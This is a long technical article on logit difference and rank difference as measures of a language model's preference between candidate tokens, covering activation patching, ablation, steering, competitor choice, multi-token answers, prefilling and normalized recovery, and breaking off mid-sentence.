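# Logit difference and rank difference as measures of a language model's preference between candidate tokens

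## Logits, token ranks and before-and-after comparisons

Logit difference and rank difference measure how strongly a language model favours one possible next word over another. Logit difference subtracts one word's raw score from the other's, and rank difference does the same with their positions in the model's ranking of everything it could have produced next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use these measures mostly to judge experiments. They change something inside a model or in its prompt, then check whether the change moved the model toward the right answer or a particular wrong one. The model's output often stays the same even when the scores behind it change considerably, so the output alone is a poor measure of the effect. Most of the confusion about the two measures is over which quantity is subtracted from which.

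### How a model scores the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. To write a longer passage, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Logit and rank measurements usually concern a single step of that loop.

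At the prompt's last position, the model produces a long list of numbers, which a final layer converts into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, converting 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Newer vocabularies are larger. The tutorial *LM head & weight tying* gives 248,320 tokens for Qwen3.5. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little in isolation, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

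A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

Softmax exponentiates each logit to make every value positive, then divides by the sum of these values to make them add up to 1. It preserves order, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. But each probability depends on all the logits, so a token's probability can fall when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same.

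Token rank comes from sorting the vocabulary by logit, highest first, and reading off a token's place. Rank 1 is the top answer, the token the model outputs if it always picks the highest logit. (Many systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, in which case the top answer is only the likeliest one.) TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a widely used interpretability library, has a real example from GPT-2 small. The prompt is a sentence about John and Mary going to a store together, and it breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". These are the five highest tokens for the next word:

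| Token | Logit | Probability | Token rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% | 1 |
| the | 15.38 | 4.67% | 2 |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% | 3 |
| them | 15.25 | 4.11% | 4 |
| his | 14.84 | 2.73% | 5 |

The ten highest-ranked tokens hold about 90% of the probability, and the other 50,247 share the rest. Logit gaps between adjacent ranks also vary. "Mary", "the" and "John" hold consecutive ranks, but the gap is 2.71 logits between "Mary" and "the" and 0.03 between "the" and "John".

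Some papers and programs count ranks from 0. The TransformerLens notebook prints "Mary" at rank 0, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, write the test for a correct answer as "Rank(Mary)==0". *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) also counts from 0, so its index 19 is the 20th most probable token. Adding 1 converts these ranks to ranks that count from 1. The difference between two ranks is the same under both conventions, so the choice matters only when someone reports a rank by itself.

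### The interventions

In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations, weights or prompt and then measures the effect on the output. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its logits, and weights are the fixed numbers produced by training.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), and the experimenter saves its activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean one. If the third run's output shifts back toward "Paris", that component probably matters for producing the answer.

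Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations, either with zeros (zero ablation) or with their average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both are in current use. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes attention heads (the components that move information between token positions), while *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces their outputs with means.

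A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's activations, at a chosen strength, to push the output toward some topic or attitude. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early example, compared token probabilities with and without steering over 500 web documents. The tokens whose probabilities rose most were mainly about weddings, the topic of the steering vector.

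As Jurafsky and Martin note, prompting changes the context and the model's activations but does not update its weights. The prompt change may be an added instruction, a few worked examples, or just a different order of the options. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) swaps the order of the options and their labels to test how much a model's choice between two texts depends on presentation.

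### What "internal preference" means

A model's internal preference between two tokens is which one scores higher, and by how much. Researchers use the verb "prefer" in the same narrow sense. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) determines which token the model prefers by subtracting one logit from the other. The preference exists in every run, even when the model outputs neither token, and an intervention can shift it without changing the answer.

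Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, show that an intervention can shift a model's preference without changing its answer. They asked Qwen3 models for a number between 1 and 30, where every answer was valid, and defined preference as the distribution of probability over those answers. In one selected case, raising the activation of a single neuron in Qwen3-4B changed the answer from 17 to 15. On a new prompt, interventions on the same neuron still pushed the probabilities in a consistent direction, but the answer stayed at 17. Recording only the answers would have missed this second effect. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) had already addressed this problem by reporting both the average logit difference and a "logit flip" rate, the percentage of cases in which the intervention reversed the sign of that difference.

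Calling a logit or rank difference a "preference" implies more than it measures, including that the model wants something. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another. The choices were coherent, in that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest. The researchers then told the models that good work on a writing task would bring about either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome. Blind judges picked the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Plain instructions to make an effort did improve the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the experiment could detect a change in quality. If stable choices between whole outcomes have no detectable effect on behaviour, a gap between two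 next-token scores on one prompt is weak evidence that a model wants anything.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret as beliefs. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that they are not estimates of how likely things are in the world. They give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that aims to predict the next toss correctly should always answer "heads", so it should give that token a probability of 100%, although the coin's chance of landing heads is only 60%. The probabilities of a model that imitates text are also unreliable as estimates, because people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen.

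Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, are more willing to talk of beliefs, but they require much more evidence than one score. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each case and checked whether a single inferred degree of belief could predict its answers. For the most capable models, it mostly could. It is still unsettled whether such a number is a belief in the full sense. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it at least plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but judge the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can measure a logit gap without settling this question, as long as they treat the result only as a fact about scores.

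### Two subtractions with one name

Papers use "difference" for two operations. The first compares two tokens in the same run by taking the logit of the target token, usually the correct answer, minus the logit of a competitor, usually a chosen wrong answer. Most papers that report a "logit difference" mean this, but "logit gap" is a less ambiguous name. The second measures a shift between two runs on the same prompt, which is the value of some quantity after an intervention minus its value before.

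Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, define both a logit difference, F, and its change under an intervention, Δ. They study mixture-of-experts models, in which certain layers each select a few of many sub-networks ("experts") for each token, and their intervention swaps a selected expert for another. F is the logit of the reference answer minus the logit of its strongest competitor, and Δ is F with the swap minus F without it. They choose both tokens before the swap and keep them fixed, since otherwise F could jump merely because a new token had become the strongest competitor. They note that these measures make sense even when the model answers incorrectly.

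In other papers, the notation or terminology can mislead readers who haven't checked the formula. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a paper on moral judgments, uses "ΔLD" for the gap within a single run between a set of words like "acceptable" and a set like "unacceptable". The delta suggests a before-and-after change, but the formula doesn't contain one. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues use "logit difference" for one token's logit in a fine-tuned model (one that has had further training) minus the same token's logit in the original model. This measures how much that token's logit shifted, without comparing it to a competing token's.

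Crossing the two measures with the two operations gives four quantities:

| | In one run | Shift: after minus before, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Logits** | Logit gap = logit of target − logit of competitor. Positive: the target scores higher. | Logit gap after − logit gap before. Positive: the scores moved toward the target. |
| **Ranks** | Rank gap = rank of competitor − rank of target. Positive: the target stands higher in the ordering. | Rank gap after − rank gap before. Positive: the places moved toward the target. |

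The rank gap is the competitor's rank minus the target's, because a better rank is a smaller number. With "Mary" as target and "John" as competitor, the GPT-2 figures above give a logit gap of 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74 and a rank gap of 3 − 1 = 2. In any one run the two gaps have the same sign, ties aside, because the ranks come from sorting the logits. The two shifts can have different signs, because a token's rank also depends on the logits of thousands of other tokens.

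A shift is calculated from two measurements on the same prompt, so shifts are paired data. In activation patching, the "before" value comes from the run that receives the patch, measured without the patch. In Zhang and Nanda's three-run procedure, this is the corrupted run. When an experiment changes the prompt, the text differs between the two runs, so the pair consists of two versions of one item, such as the same question with its options in either order.

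Pairing matters because the logit gap varies widely between prompts. In the TransformerLens notebook, GPT-2 small's gap on eight sentences of the John-and-Mary type ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, with an average of 3.55. If an ablation lowered every gap by 0.5, comparing each sentence with itself would show eight shifts of −0.5. Comparing all the "before" values with all the "after" values, without matching them by sentence, would show two groups that overlap almost entirely, making the shift hard to see. Statisticians have separate tests for paired and unpaired data, and *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses between them according to whether it compares the same entities under two conditions or two distinct groups.

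### Paris and Rome

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", with Paris as the target and Rome as the competitor. Rome is a natural choice, being the answer to the corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. Suppose an experimenter ablates one attention head and gets the following values, which are invented for illustration:

| | Paris: logit (rank) | Rome: logit (rank) | Logit gap | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
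| Before | 17.0 (1) | 13.0 (6) | 4.0 | 5 |
| After | 15.5 (1) | 14.0 (3) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Shift | | | −2.5 | −3 |

Between the two runs, the logit gap shrank by more than half and Rome rose three places in the ranking. This effect would not appear in a record of outputs, because the top answer is Paris in both runs.

Now we patch an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into a run on "The Colosseum is in". Paris is still the target, although it is the wrong answer to this prompt, so the logit difference starts below zero, say at −3.0. If the patch raises it to −1.0, the shift is +2.0 toward Paris, but Rome still has the higher logit.

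## Choosing the tokens to compare and where to read them

Any two tokens have a logit difference and a rank difference, so a poorly chosen pair still gives an ordinary-looking number. Researchers choose the tokens and the position before measuring, and a different choice can reverse the sign of the result.

### The competitor

The task usually supplies the target, but the experimenter has to choose the competitor. Huang and Liu's study of number choice shows how much depends on it. The table gives the probabilities of three answers before and after the single-neuron edit that changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15, as shares of the total for all thirty numbers:

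| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 |

With 17 as the target and 23 as the competitor, the edit raises the log ratio of the target's probability to the competitor's by 0.40. (For two single tokens, this equals the logit difference.) With 15 as the competitor, the edit lowers it by 0.42. Both figures are correct, but 23 had almost no probability in either run, so a gain against it is a poor guide to what the model will write.

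A sensible default is to use the strongest competitor from the unmodified run and keep that token fixed afterwards. Xu and colleagues do this in their expert-swapping experiments. They choose the competitor from a pool of the answer options and other tokens that scored high before the swap, so it may not be one of the answer options.

Looking up the strongest competitor again after the intervention gives a different measure. Suppose an intervention leaves the logit of Paris alone, lowers Rome's and raises London's (invented figures):

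| | Paris | Rome | London | Gap to Rome | Gap to strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.0 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| After | 17.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Shift | | | | +2.0 | −1.0 |

The recomputed gap can never show a larger gain than the fixed one, because both start from the same value and the strongest competitor afterwards scores at least as high as Rome. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, some other token may well have overtaken Rome, so recomputing tends to understate movement toward the target. It is still the right way to measure how safely the target holds first place, as long as the researcher reports it as that.

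Option letters need another precaution because models tend to favour some letters regardless of what the options contain. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) found a large bias of this kind, mostly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study shuffled each item's options once and kept that order in every condition, so that a change of letter could not be mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

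### A third candidate

A logit gap can grow because the target's logit rises or because the competitor's falls. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) separates the two in John-and-Mary prompts, using Pythia, a family of small models with public snapshots from throughout training. Early in training, these models favour the repeated name, John, over the correct one, Mary. Replacing the second "John" in the prompt with a third name moved the 160-million-parameter model's average gap by 0.833 toward the correct name. John's logit fell by 0.681, and Mary's rose by 0.152.

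Raw logits cannot fully settle who gained, since adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. A third name gives a point of reference. Dahiya and Blondin therefore report a second measure beside the usual gap:

three-name margin = logit of the correct name − the higher of (logit of the repeated name, logit of an unrelated name)

The unrelated name does not appear in the prompt. This formula also takes a maximum, but only over two names the researchers chose in advance.

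In their main experiment, they identified attention heads that promote the repeated name and replaced those heads' outputs with averages from other prompts. These are the shifts, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Two-name gap | Three-name margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, retrained | +0.180 [0.004, 0.362] | +0.115 [−0.072, 0.292] |
| Pythia 160M | +0.804 [0.529, 1.132] | +0.501 [0.209, 0.846] |
| Pythia 410M | +0.285 [0.179, 0.388] | +0.226 [0.103, 0.345] |
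| Pythia 1B | +0.381 [0.165, 0.640] | +0.139 [−0.064, 0.404] |

The replacement made the correct name gain on the repeated name in all four models. In the stricter three-name comparison, which checks whether the correct name also gained on an unrelated name, the interval excludes zero in only two models. This evidence is weaker, but it doesn't show that there was no effect, because the intervals allow for variation between sentence templates and each model had only three or four templates. When the researchers resampled only items, all four three-name intervals excluded zero. They warn against treating the two measures as estimates of the same thing.

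Even three candidates may not include the token the model outputs. At the point in training where the 160M model did worst, its top answer was neither John nor Mary on 98.67% of prompts, yet the gap between the two names still showed a clear preference for the repeated one.

### Several tokens for one answer

Many answers have more than one spelling, such as "Yes" and "yes", and some questions concern a whole category of words. Researchers mostly turn such a set of tokens into a single score in one of two ways:

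mean logit = sum of the tokens' logits ÷ number of tokens

log of summed probabilities = log(sum of the tokens' probabilities)

Two ways to score a set of tokens are the mean of its logits and the log of the sum of its exponentiated logits. With either method, the preference is the target set's score minus the competitor set's. The mean weights every token equally, while the log of the sum weights each token by its share of the set's probability. For example, in a set of four tokens with logits 10, 8, 2 and 0, raising the last logit from 0 to 4 increases the mean by 1.0 but the log of the sum by only 0.002. Raising the first from 10 to 11 instead increases the mean by 0.25 and the log of the sum by 0.92. The log of the sum is also higher for larger sets, since doubling the number of equally likely tokens adds 0.69.

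When several tokens stand for the same answer, it is natural to sum over them, because any of them gives that answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) does this when simulating voters, so "Don" and "Tru" both count toward Donald Trump. The moral-judgment study *Rule vs. Consequence* sums over "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" on one side and the four matching negatives on the other.

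That study takes logarithms because the raw probabilities were lopsided. In 59% of its benchmark examples, "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is one percentage point, which would hardly affect an average of probability changes, but it is 0.69 on the log scale. A log scale can also make an intervention look more consequential than it is. Steering shifted the measure by 0.6 to 2.9 on average, depending on the type of question, while overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

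*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tests whether a model expects a person or an inanimate cause to come next. The expected continuation is a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". Many nouns could complete each prompt, so the paper averages logits over 401 to 450 nouns of each kind, depending on the model. Averaging limits the influence of nouns that happen to suit one prompt, such as "captain" after a sentence about manoeuvring a ship.

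They compared this mean with two alternatives. One averaged only the highest-scoring nouns in each set, in case hundreds of irrelevant words diluted the signal. The other used the difference between the sets' mean probabilities. They kept the full mean because it was stable across their four models, whereas the probability differences were too compressed to be useful. Dilution still seems to me a fair worry with any such mean, because small changes in the scores of hundreds of implausible nouns can shift it without changing what the model is likely to write.

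The choice of set score also determined which prompt pairs the paper used to search for the responsible components. A pair counted as a success if the score was positive for the first prompt and negative for the second, and the search used only successful pairs. Between 45% and 50% of the 9,532 pairs succeeded, compared with 25% expected by chance.

A set of tokens can also hold substantial probability without containing the top token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined questions where the correct answer's possible first tokens together held at least 20% of the probability. In 128 of these cases, Qwen3.5-9B began with a token outside the set and answered wrongly. The comparison group of correct answers had 840 cases.

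### Answers longer than one token

Qwen3-4B writes 17 as two tokens, "1" and then "7". When Huang and Liu's edit changed the answer from 17 to 15, the model output "1" first in both runs. At that position the target and the competitor are the same token, so the logit difference and the rank difference are both zero before and after the edit. Comparing "1" with "2" would not help, because that measures the choice of leading digit.

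The change appears one position later. With "1" already in the text, the logit of "7" minus the logit of "5" went from +0.390 to −0.030. The researchers had switched the edit off before the model processed the "1", so the edit affected the second digit through activations stored from earlier positions.

Huang and Liu selected this prompt because the answer flipped. It also began unusually close to a tie, with a log-probability gap between 17 and 15 of 0.390 before the edit, compared with a median of about 19.8 across their eighteen prompts. The edit moved that gap toward 15 in all eighteen, by 0.28 on average. Shifts that can't be seen from the first token were therefore common in this set, but only one changed the most likely answer.

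When candidates share their opening tokens, an experimenter can supply the shared part and measure at the first position where they differ. Otherwise the whole answer needs a score:

score of a two-token answer = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first)

Raw logits are not enough to compare answers that span several tokens. The second tokens follow different first tokens, so their softmax denominators differ and no longer cancel. Each extra token also lowers an answer's total log-probability, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage.

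Dahiya and Blondin avoided that problem by using names of exactly two tokens each. On 120 prompts, the correct name's score was on average 2.255 below the repeated name's early in training and 2.848 above it at the end, so the early preference for the wrong name did not depend on having one-token names. Numbers also need an end marker, so Huang and Liu count an answer only if something other than a digit follows it. Otherwise, the probability of "1" would include the probability of every number from 10 to 19. Token rank has no direct equivalent for whole answers, although a researcher can rank the answers within the candidate set.

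Always picking the likeliest next token does not necessarily produce the likeliest answer, as *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) points out for ratings from 0 to 100. Suppose 70 has a probability of 0.3, 20 and 25 have 0.2 each, and the ratings starting with any other digit have a total of at most 0.1 per digit. A model that writes one digit at a time then starts with "2", which has a total probability of 0.4, and so never writes 70.

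### When the first token is not the answer

Measuring at the start of a reply assumes that the reply starts with the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. A model may open with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is A", so that its first token is not an option. Or the first token may look like an option but mean something else, as in "A possible answer could be C".

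The proposed remedy is prefilling, which means starting the reply with a fixed phrase such as "The correct option is:" and reading the next token. Across eight models and fourteen benchmarks, prefilling raised each model's average accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with no change to the model's weights, so much of the original shortfall evidently came from reading the answer in the wrong place.

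Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a more extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked the model how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. Qwen3-4B started to answer the quoted question instead. Its top token was an answer letter on 118 of 120 prompts, and the five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The usual scoring method still returned a forecast, because it rescales the probabilities of the permitted replies to add up to 1. Across three Qwen3 models, those forecasts separated correct from incorrect readers no better than chance (0.493 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Prefilling the reply raised the score to 0.615.

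A logit gap between two of those numbers would have the same defect, because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the candidates' first tokens and treating a median total below 0.5 as a warning. A gap between very improbable tokens can still carry information, but the researcher has to check it against some outcome. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether a proposed answer to a trivia question was true. "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most about 5 in 100 million, but comparing the two separated right answers from wrong ones well (0.860 on the same scale).

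Evidence on how often first-token scores and written answers disagree is mixed. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* cites earlier work that found a mismatch above 60% on one dataset of subjective questions. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of obtaining survey answers from ten models. On all three voting surveys, first-token probabilities matched human respondents less well than answers obtained by forcing the model to write one of the permitted options. First-token probabilities were also less stable when the format or order of the options changed. This evidence about validity is indirect because the researchers compared the answers with people's answers rather than with the model's own free text.

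Other experiments found close agreement between token scores and generated answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the scores of two versions of OLMo-2 matched their generated answers 98.8% to 99.9% of the time. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) sampled 100 answers per question from OLMo-7B and found that their distribution closely followed the token probabilities. Agreement evidently depends on the model and the prompt, so a result from one setup may not hold in another. An intervention can also change how replies begin, so agreement is worth checking both with and without it.

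Prefilling can itself cause tokenization problems. Guo and colleagues tested a rating prompt that lacked a space before the answer. Adding a space before each option raised the options' combined probability in Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical. The safe procedure is to tokenize the candidates as continuations of the exact prompt, including any prefilled text, and to use that same text before and after the intervention.

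### Checklist before measuring

1. Choose the target and competitor from the unmodified run, and keep both for every intervention on that prompt.
2. Record a third plausible candidate and the top answer.
3. Sum probabilities over spellings of one answer. Average logits only if every word in a category should count equally.
4. Tokenize the candidates after the exact prompt. Measure where they first differ, or score the whole answers.
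5. Add up the candidates' probabilities before and after the intervention, and investigate if the median total is below one half.
6. Generate full answers for a sample of prompts in both conditions and compare them with the scores.

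## Measuring preference by logit difference

After choosing the two tokens and the position, a researcher subtracts one token's logit from the other's to get the logit difference. A difference such as 3.5 is hard to interpret until one converts it into odds.

### From logits to odds

In the softmax formula, the two tokens' probabilities have the same denominator, so dividing one probability by the other cancels it:

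P(target) ÷ P(competitor) = exp(logit of target − logit of competitor)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

logit gap = log(P(target) ÷ P(competitor))

The logit gap is therefore the log-odds of the target against the competitor. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report an average gap of about 3.5 for GPT-2 small on John-and-Mary sentences, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. For the single prompt in the TransformerLens notebook, "Mary" is 15.4 times as probable as "John". The natural logarithm of 15.4 is about 2.74, which matches the difference between their logits.

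| Logit gap | Odds, target to competitor | Target's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 3.5 | 33 to 1 | 97.1% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The last column is the probability the target would have if the two candidates were the only possible outputs. Some papers report this probability instead of the logit difference. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the probability always rises with the logit difference, so both measures rank prompts in the same order.

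Adding a constant to the logit difference multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a shift of +0.69 doubles them whether they started at 1 to 100 or at 50 to 1. The average logit difference across prompts corresponds to the geometric mean of the odds, which can be far below their ordinary average. For example, two prompts with logit differences of 1 and 6 have odds of about 2.7 to 1 and 403 to 1. Their average logit difference is 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, while the ordinary average of their odds is about 203 to 1.

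Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the model's predictions nor the gap. A third token's logit doesn't affect the gap either, because the softmax denominator cancels. Suppose an intervention on the John-and-Mary prompt raises the logit of "the" by 5 and changes no other logit. The probability of "the" rises to 87.9%, "Mary" falls from 70.1% to 8.9% and "John" falls from 4.5% to 0.6%, but the gap between the names is still 2.74.

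Zhang and Nanda consider it a strength of logit difference that equal changes to both logits cancel out. Some attention heads might raise the logits of all names equally, which helps the model produce a name but not choose the right one. Such a head would leave the logit difference unchanged, but it would raise both the logit and the probability of "Mary".

But the same cancellation means the gap can be large even when neither token is a likely output. A target with a probability of one in a billion and a competitor with one in a trillion have a gap of 6.9, larger than any in the table. Dahiya and Blondin's three-name margin detects some of these cases, and the candidates' combined probability detects all of them. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's excess log loss on a fixed set of answers, over a reference that considers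 only those answers, is exactly the sum of two terms. The first depends on how the model divides probability among the answers, and it is the only term a logit gap carries information about. The second is −log(the answers' combined probability), which is about 0.001 if the answers hold 99.9% of the probability and 3.0 if they hold 5%.

Temperature, a setting that makes sampled text more or less random, rescales the gap because the sampler divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. A gap of 3.5 becomes 1.75 at temperature 2 (odds of 5.8 to 1) and 7.0 at temperature 0.5 (1,097 to 1). Measuring the gap from the raw logits avoids this. If the software returns only adjusted scores, multiplying their gap by the temperature recovers the original value.

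### How contributions add up

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, sets out the final step. The model multiplies its last vector, u, by a matrix that has one row of numbers for each token, so that

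logit of a token = (that token's row) · u

logit gap = (target's row − competitor's row) · u

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If u is a sum of component outputs, the gap is also a sum, with one term per component. An experimenter can then attribute, for example, +1.2 of the gap to one head and −0.4 to another.

Probabilities do not split among components this way. If three components each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −3, the difference goes to −1, 1 and 3, and the target's share of the two tokens' combined probability rises from 4.7% to 26.9%, 73.1% and 95.3%. The middle component appears to contribute about twice as much as each of the others only because it came second.

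The sum is exact only up to a final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Makelov and colleagues describe layer normalization as linear apart from this scaling, and note that the scale varies little across examples in a trained model. They were discussing the inputs to certain attention heads, but the algebra is the same at the last layer. An intervention can change the scale, however, and then the contributions no longer predict its effect exactly. Suppose three components contribute 30, 15 and −5 before scaling, and the scale is 10, so the gap is 4.0. Removing the second component would reduce the gap to 2.5 if the scale stayed at 10, but only to about 2.8 if the scale shrank to 9.

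A component's direct contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it, because later components read the residual stream and their outputs change in response. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which normally inactive backup components took over after an ablation. Zhang and Nanda found that interactions can also increase an effect. When they tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, patching several adjacent layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching them one at a time. The effects of separate interventions therefore may not add up, even though direct contributions do.

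The linear approximation is still accurate enough to be useful for prediction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) multiplies a steering vector by the same token matrix to estimate how much it should raise the target token's logit. Across five models, this estimate correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked on different concepts.

### Normalized recovery

A shift of +2.0 may be most of what a patch could achieve on one prompt and a small part on another. Activation patching supplies a natural yardstick, since the experimenter also has the gap from the clean run:

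recovery = (patched gap − corrupted gap) ÷ (clean gap − corrupted gap)

A score of 0 means the patch left the gap unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean gap. In the Paris and Rome example, the patch raised the gap from −3.0 to −1.0. Reaching the clean gap of 4.0 would have taken an increase of 7.0, so recovery is 2.0 ÷ 7.0, or 0.29. Scores can exceed 1, and they can fall below 0 if the patch moves the gap the wrong way.

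The recovery score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted gaps are close together. Suppose a patch shifts the gap by 0.5 on each of two pairs of prompts, and the denominators (the differences between the clean and corrupted gaps) are 7.0 and 0.2. The recovery scores are 0.07 and 2.5, and their average of 1.29 looks like complete restoration. Dividing the total shift by the sum of the denominators gives 0.14.

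Chlon and colleagues dealt with this by discarding pairs with small denominators. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read a sequence of random 0s and 1s and predicted the next symbol. The clean and corrupted sequences had different counts, and they patched activations from one into the other to test whether the model used the count. They generated 256 pairs and kept 229. Patching the full activation at layer 26 restored 0.928 of the gap on average (95% interval 0.887 to 0.969), and patching a small learned part of it restored 0.854. Patching a random part of the same size gave −0.051, so the high scores did not come just from disturbing the model.

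Discarding about a tenth of the pairs restricts the average to pairs whose prompts the model already distinguished clearly, and patching may also work best on those pairs. The safest course is to fix the cut-off before patching, report how many pairs it removes, and also give the average raw shift over all the pairs.

### Logit difference and probability

Many early patching studies measured the probability of the correct answer instead of a logit gap. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on the question of where a model retrieves facts. An influential 2022 hypothesis by Meng and colleagues placed this at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL's MLP layers (the components that process each token position separately) on 145 pairs of factual prompts, five adjacent layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the last subject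 token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens:

| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token dominates when effects are measured by probability, but its lead is slight in the first row and gone in the second when they are measured by logit difference. A plausible reason is that the last token has a few large effects and the middle tokens have many small ones. When the answer starts out improbable, equal steps in logits produce growing steps in probability, so a few large shifts count for more than many small ones with the same total. Support for the hypothesis therefore depended heavily on the measure. The experiment cannot determine which ratio is closer to the truth, because it has no independent record of where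 the fact is stored.

Probability is an even weaker measure for components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name in John-and-Mary sentences. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's clean activation into a corrupted run, which should reduce the correct name's probability further. But that probability already averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it could not fall by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022 and fell short of this threshold, but both heads were detected using logit difference.

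To confirm the explanation, they replaced the names in the corrupted prompt with three unrelated ones. The original correct name then had a probability of about 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both heads, while logit difference could still detect them. Logit difference has no lower bound, so it can keep falling even when the answer is already very improbable.

Taking the logarithm of the probability also removes the floor. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of measuring how much a change to a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on up to 1,347 multiple-choice questions in each of eight languages. They cut the reasoning to its first third, replaced it with dots, changed one word to its opposite, or paraphrased most of it. For each intervention, they recorded the drop in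 the probability of the model's original answer, the drop in its log-probability, and whether the answer changed.

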